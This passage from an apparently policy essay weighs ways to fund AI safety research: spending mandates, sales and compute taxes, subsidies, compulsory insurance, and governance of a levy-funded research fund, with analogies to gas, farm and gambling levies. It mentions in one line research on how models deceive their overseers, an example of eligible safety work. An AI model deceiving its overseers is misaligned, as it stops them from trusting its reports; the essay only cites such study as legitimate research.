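GTI claims that the original institute delivered about $8.50 in benefits for every dollar it spent, and Edelstein gives a range of $4 to $9. These estimates depend heavily on who deserves credit for shale gas, which Edelstein says saves American consumers $50 billion a year. The institute and its successor spent $577 million on shale and similar gas sources between 1978 and 2013. If their work accounted for 2 percent of one year's savings, it would have paid for itself, before allowing for inflation. But drilling companies and the Department of Energy also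 helped develop shale gas, and nobody can say exactly how much later it would have arrived without the institute.

### Australia's farm levies

Australia combines levies with matching government funds. Under a law passed in 1989, farmers pay their industry's research corporation a levy on what they sell. Grain growers pay 0.99 percent of the value of most crops. The government matches each corporation's research spending up to 0.5 percent of the value of the industry's output. Around 2010, it was contributing a little over A$200 million a year across all the corporations. Woolgrowers were already paying a research levy in the 1930s, so there is no clean comparison with a voluntary system.

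Farmers influence both the levy rate and the research it funds. Woolgrowers vote on their levy every three years, and in 2018 they chose to cut it from 2 to 1.5 percent of the value of their wool. The corporations decide which projects to fund after consulting growers and the government.

Evaluations for the corporations estimate a return of about A$11 per dollar over 25 years. But if farmers receive most of that return, they have good reason to pay for the research without a government match. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, made this argument in 2011 and recommended halving the limit on matching. It also proposed a separate body for research that no single industry had much reason to fund, such as work on land and water. The government kept the existing limit.

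Labs could run a similar corporation, and they would probably fund work that helps them all, such as making agents more reliable. They would have less reason to vote for research that mainly protects the public.

### Spending rules, taxes and subsidies for AI

The best-known target for AI comes from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who in 2024 asked large technology companies and public funders to spend one-third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. A law could impose the same share. A lab with a research budget of $12 billion would then have to spend $4 billion, more than twice what Manifund expects philanthropists to give in 2026. Spending that much well would be difficult while experienced researchers are scarce, and labs in Gan's model race faster when they have to spend more on safety. Labs that kept their results secret might also duplicate one another's work.

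A tax on sales would put the money into a common fund instead. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at the 1.1 percent top rate of Britain's gambling levy it would pay about $740 million a year. If a fifth of that went to research, as it does in Britain, Anthropic alone would contribute almost $150 million a year.

A tax on the computing power used for training would raise money and also make racing more expensive. These two aims conflict, because a tax high enough to slow training sharply would leave less training to tax.

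Several prominent proposals to charge AI companies are about jobs. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from using AI models could go to the government for redistribution. At Anthropic's current sales that would be about $2 billion a year, but he didn't suggest reserving any of it for safety research. The same year, US Senator Mark Kelly proposed an AI Horizon Fund, which would collect money from leading AI companies mainly for workers and infrastructure.

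Recent safety rules mostly concern what labs must disclose or check. California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but sets no minimum for research spending. It also provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, whose purposes include research on safe AI, but leaves the funding to later budgets. The White House accord of September 2026 has four layers of control, none of which is a payment into a research fund.

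Governments could also subsidise labs' own research. Trout lists several proposals for tax incentives, including one from the legal scholars Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel and one from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In the five-lab example, the subsidy must cover 80 percent of research spending to reach the optimum, because each lab receives only a fifth of the benefit of its research. Each lab spends 10 on research and gets 8 back, and the government recovers the cost by taxing each lab a flat 8. A lab would owe this tax even if it left the research to others.

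### Compulsory insurance

Insurers have a reason to fund safety research, since fewer accidents mean fewer claims. American car insurers, for example, fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars. A law requiring labs to insure against AI accidents could therefore lead insurers to fund safety research without a tax.

Whether insurers would fund alignment research depends largely on how many of them cover the labs. Suppose a $100 million study would lower each of five labs' chance of a $20 billion insured loss by 0.2 percentage points, reducing expected claims by $40 million per lab. If each lab had a different insurer, none would pay for the study alone, because each would save only $40 million. A single insurer covering all five labs would save $200 million, so it would fund the study.

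Trout therefore prefers one specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). It would cover catastrophic accidents, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Trout would not let a lab meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because the lab would then mostly be insuring itself.

But insurance may make a lab less careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. An insurer can respond by making the lab pay part of each loss, charging riskier labs more, or refusing to cover labs that ignore its safety rules. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged companies to meet formal requirements without reducing risk. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, but a mutual run by the labs might be reluctant to impose strict rules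 on its owners.

Insurance also doesn't cover harm above the policy limit, much as a lab's owners can't lose more than the lab is worth. An insurer would have no financial reason to study how to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Compulsory insurance is therefore a better way to fund research on large but survivable accidents than on the worst cases.

### Relabelling ordinary work as safety

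A lab required to spend a third of its research budget on safety can comply by relabeling product work it would do anyway, such as training a model to follow instructions. Subsidies create a similar incentive. At a subsidy rate of 80 percent, a lab that relabeled $100 million of product work as safety research would receive $80 million.

FERC faced the same difficulty when it tried to divide gas research into a compulsory core and a voluntary programme. The core was to include only work with broad benefits that no part of the industry could easily capture, which is close to the definition of a public good. Of the institute's 12 research divisions, two seemed to belong in the core and four in the voluntary programme. The other six did both kinds of work, so FERC planned to examine projects one by one.

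A similar rule for AI could count only research that a lab would have little commercial reason to do, and that it publishes or outsiders can use. Auditors might accept a study of how models deceive their overseers but reject the routine training of a customer-service agent. Another safeguard would be to measure how much a project also improves capabilities, as the alignment fund discussed earlier would. Both tests would still leave many borderline cases.

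Governments could avoid the problem by regulating results such as accident rates, which a lab can't relabel. In Tsoy's model, requiring a minimum level of safety raises investment in safety, whether the requirement applies to the AI provider or to the businesses that use its model. Tsoy notes that a weak standard could backfire in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which had a single business customer. But Tsoy considers only everyday errors, and nobody yet has a reliable measure of deception in future systems on which to base a standard.

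A cash levy paid to an outside fund is the simplest way to stop labs from counting capability research as safety research, because they hand over money instead of reporting their own spending. Applicants to the fund can still describe capability research as safety research, but the fund can turn them down. As with a contract among the labs, the law would also have to set a minimum for internal alignment research, or labs could cut that research by the amount they paid.

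### Who controls the fund

Companies that pay a levy usually want to influence how the fund spends it. The gas programme suggests that the payers with the most to gain can dominate. Utilities relied on the surcharge more than anyone else, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* (2001). Under GTI's 2004 proposal, almost 40 percent of the budget would have gone to local distribution and less than 15 percent to gas supply. The utilities' association supported the proposal, while independent producers complained that earlier research had neglected exploration and production.

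Britain tried to prevent this by giving gambling companies no say over how public bodies spend the levy, as the government promised when it announced the plan. GambleAware had also kept the industry out of its decisions, but four donors could still take away most of its income by ending their gifts, a threat that a compulsory levy removes.

Shutting labs out completely would do more harm in AI than in gambling. Labs know which problems arise in training the largest models, and outside researchers often need access to those models. One compromise would let labs suggest topics and provide access while an independent panel awarded the grants. The panel could publish its reasons and exclude anyone with a financial interest in a lab, though excluding them would be hard because many experts have worked for labs or own shares in them.

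Requiring research to benefit the consumers who fund it can also narrow its scope. In 1989 a federal court told FERC to check that gas research would benefit, within a reasonable time, the customers paying for it. A similar test for AI might favour research on making chatbots more reliable over research on systems that don't exist yet. A law creating an AI levy could avoid this by stating that the fund should protect the public, including future generations.

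### Labs that move abroad

A levy on labs in one country may encourage them to move abroad, or may help their foreign competitors. Tsoy finds that strict safety rules reduce profits and could lead a model provider to leave the market. A charge can also be hard to maintain when only some competitors pay it. Pipelines wanted to discount the gas surcharge so they could compete with fuels without one.

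FERC proposed to solve this by charging every interstate pipeline, whether or not it belonged to the institute. An equivalent AI levy would charge labs on their sales to a country's customers, wherever the labs are based. The British gambling levy works roughly this way, because foreign websites need a British licence to serve customers in Britain. A lab can move a training run abroad much more easily than it can persuade its customers to move, so a sales levy is harder to avoid than a tax on training.

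A sales levy could miss companies that download a publicly available model and run it on their own machines, because there may be no sale to tax. A charge on cloud computing would cover some of this use but would also fall on customers doing unrelated work. Governments could agree on a common rate, but each would be tempted to attract labs with a lower one. A rate of about 1 percent would probably drive away few labs, because the customers in a large market are worth far more to them than the levy costs.

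### How much waste a levy can afford

Officials may choose worse projects than labs or philanthropists would. In the five-lab example, a levy of 10 per lab raises 50. The labs would still be better off than under voluntary funding if at least 23 of that was spent usefully and the rest achieved nothing, so the government could waste just over half the money. That margin is smaller if the labs profit from their own research, and it disappears if the fund supports work that makes AI more dangerous.

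UKRI's gambling programme shows what a sudden increase in funding can produce. By August 2026 it had supported an evidence centre, 19 research partnerships and more than 30 rapid reviews of existing studies, at least four of them about sport. Reviews are a sensible first step in a neglected field, but also an easy way to spend money before researchers are ready for larger projects.

A government could divide an AI levy among several funders with different expertise, so that one funder's poor judgment would not determine what the whole field studies. Some of the money could go to programmes that already have more good applicants than they can support, such as Britain's Alignment Project.

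The government would also have to choose how quickly to raise the rate. Starting low would give the field time to train researchers, but a levy below what labs already give may add nothing. The government could instead start well above that level and let the fund save what it can't yet spend well, as GTI proposed to do with any surplus from its surcharge. The law would need to protect those savings, because a finance ministry would be tempted to spend a large balance on something else.
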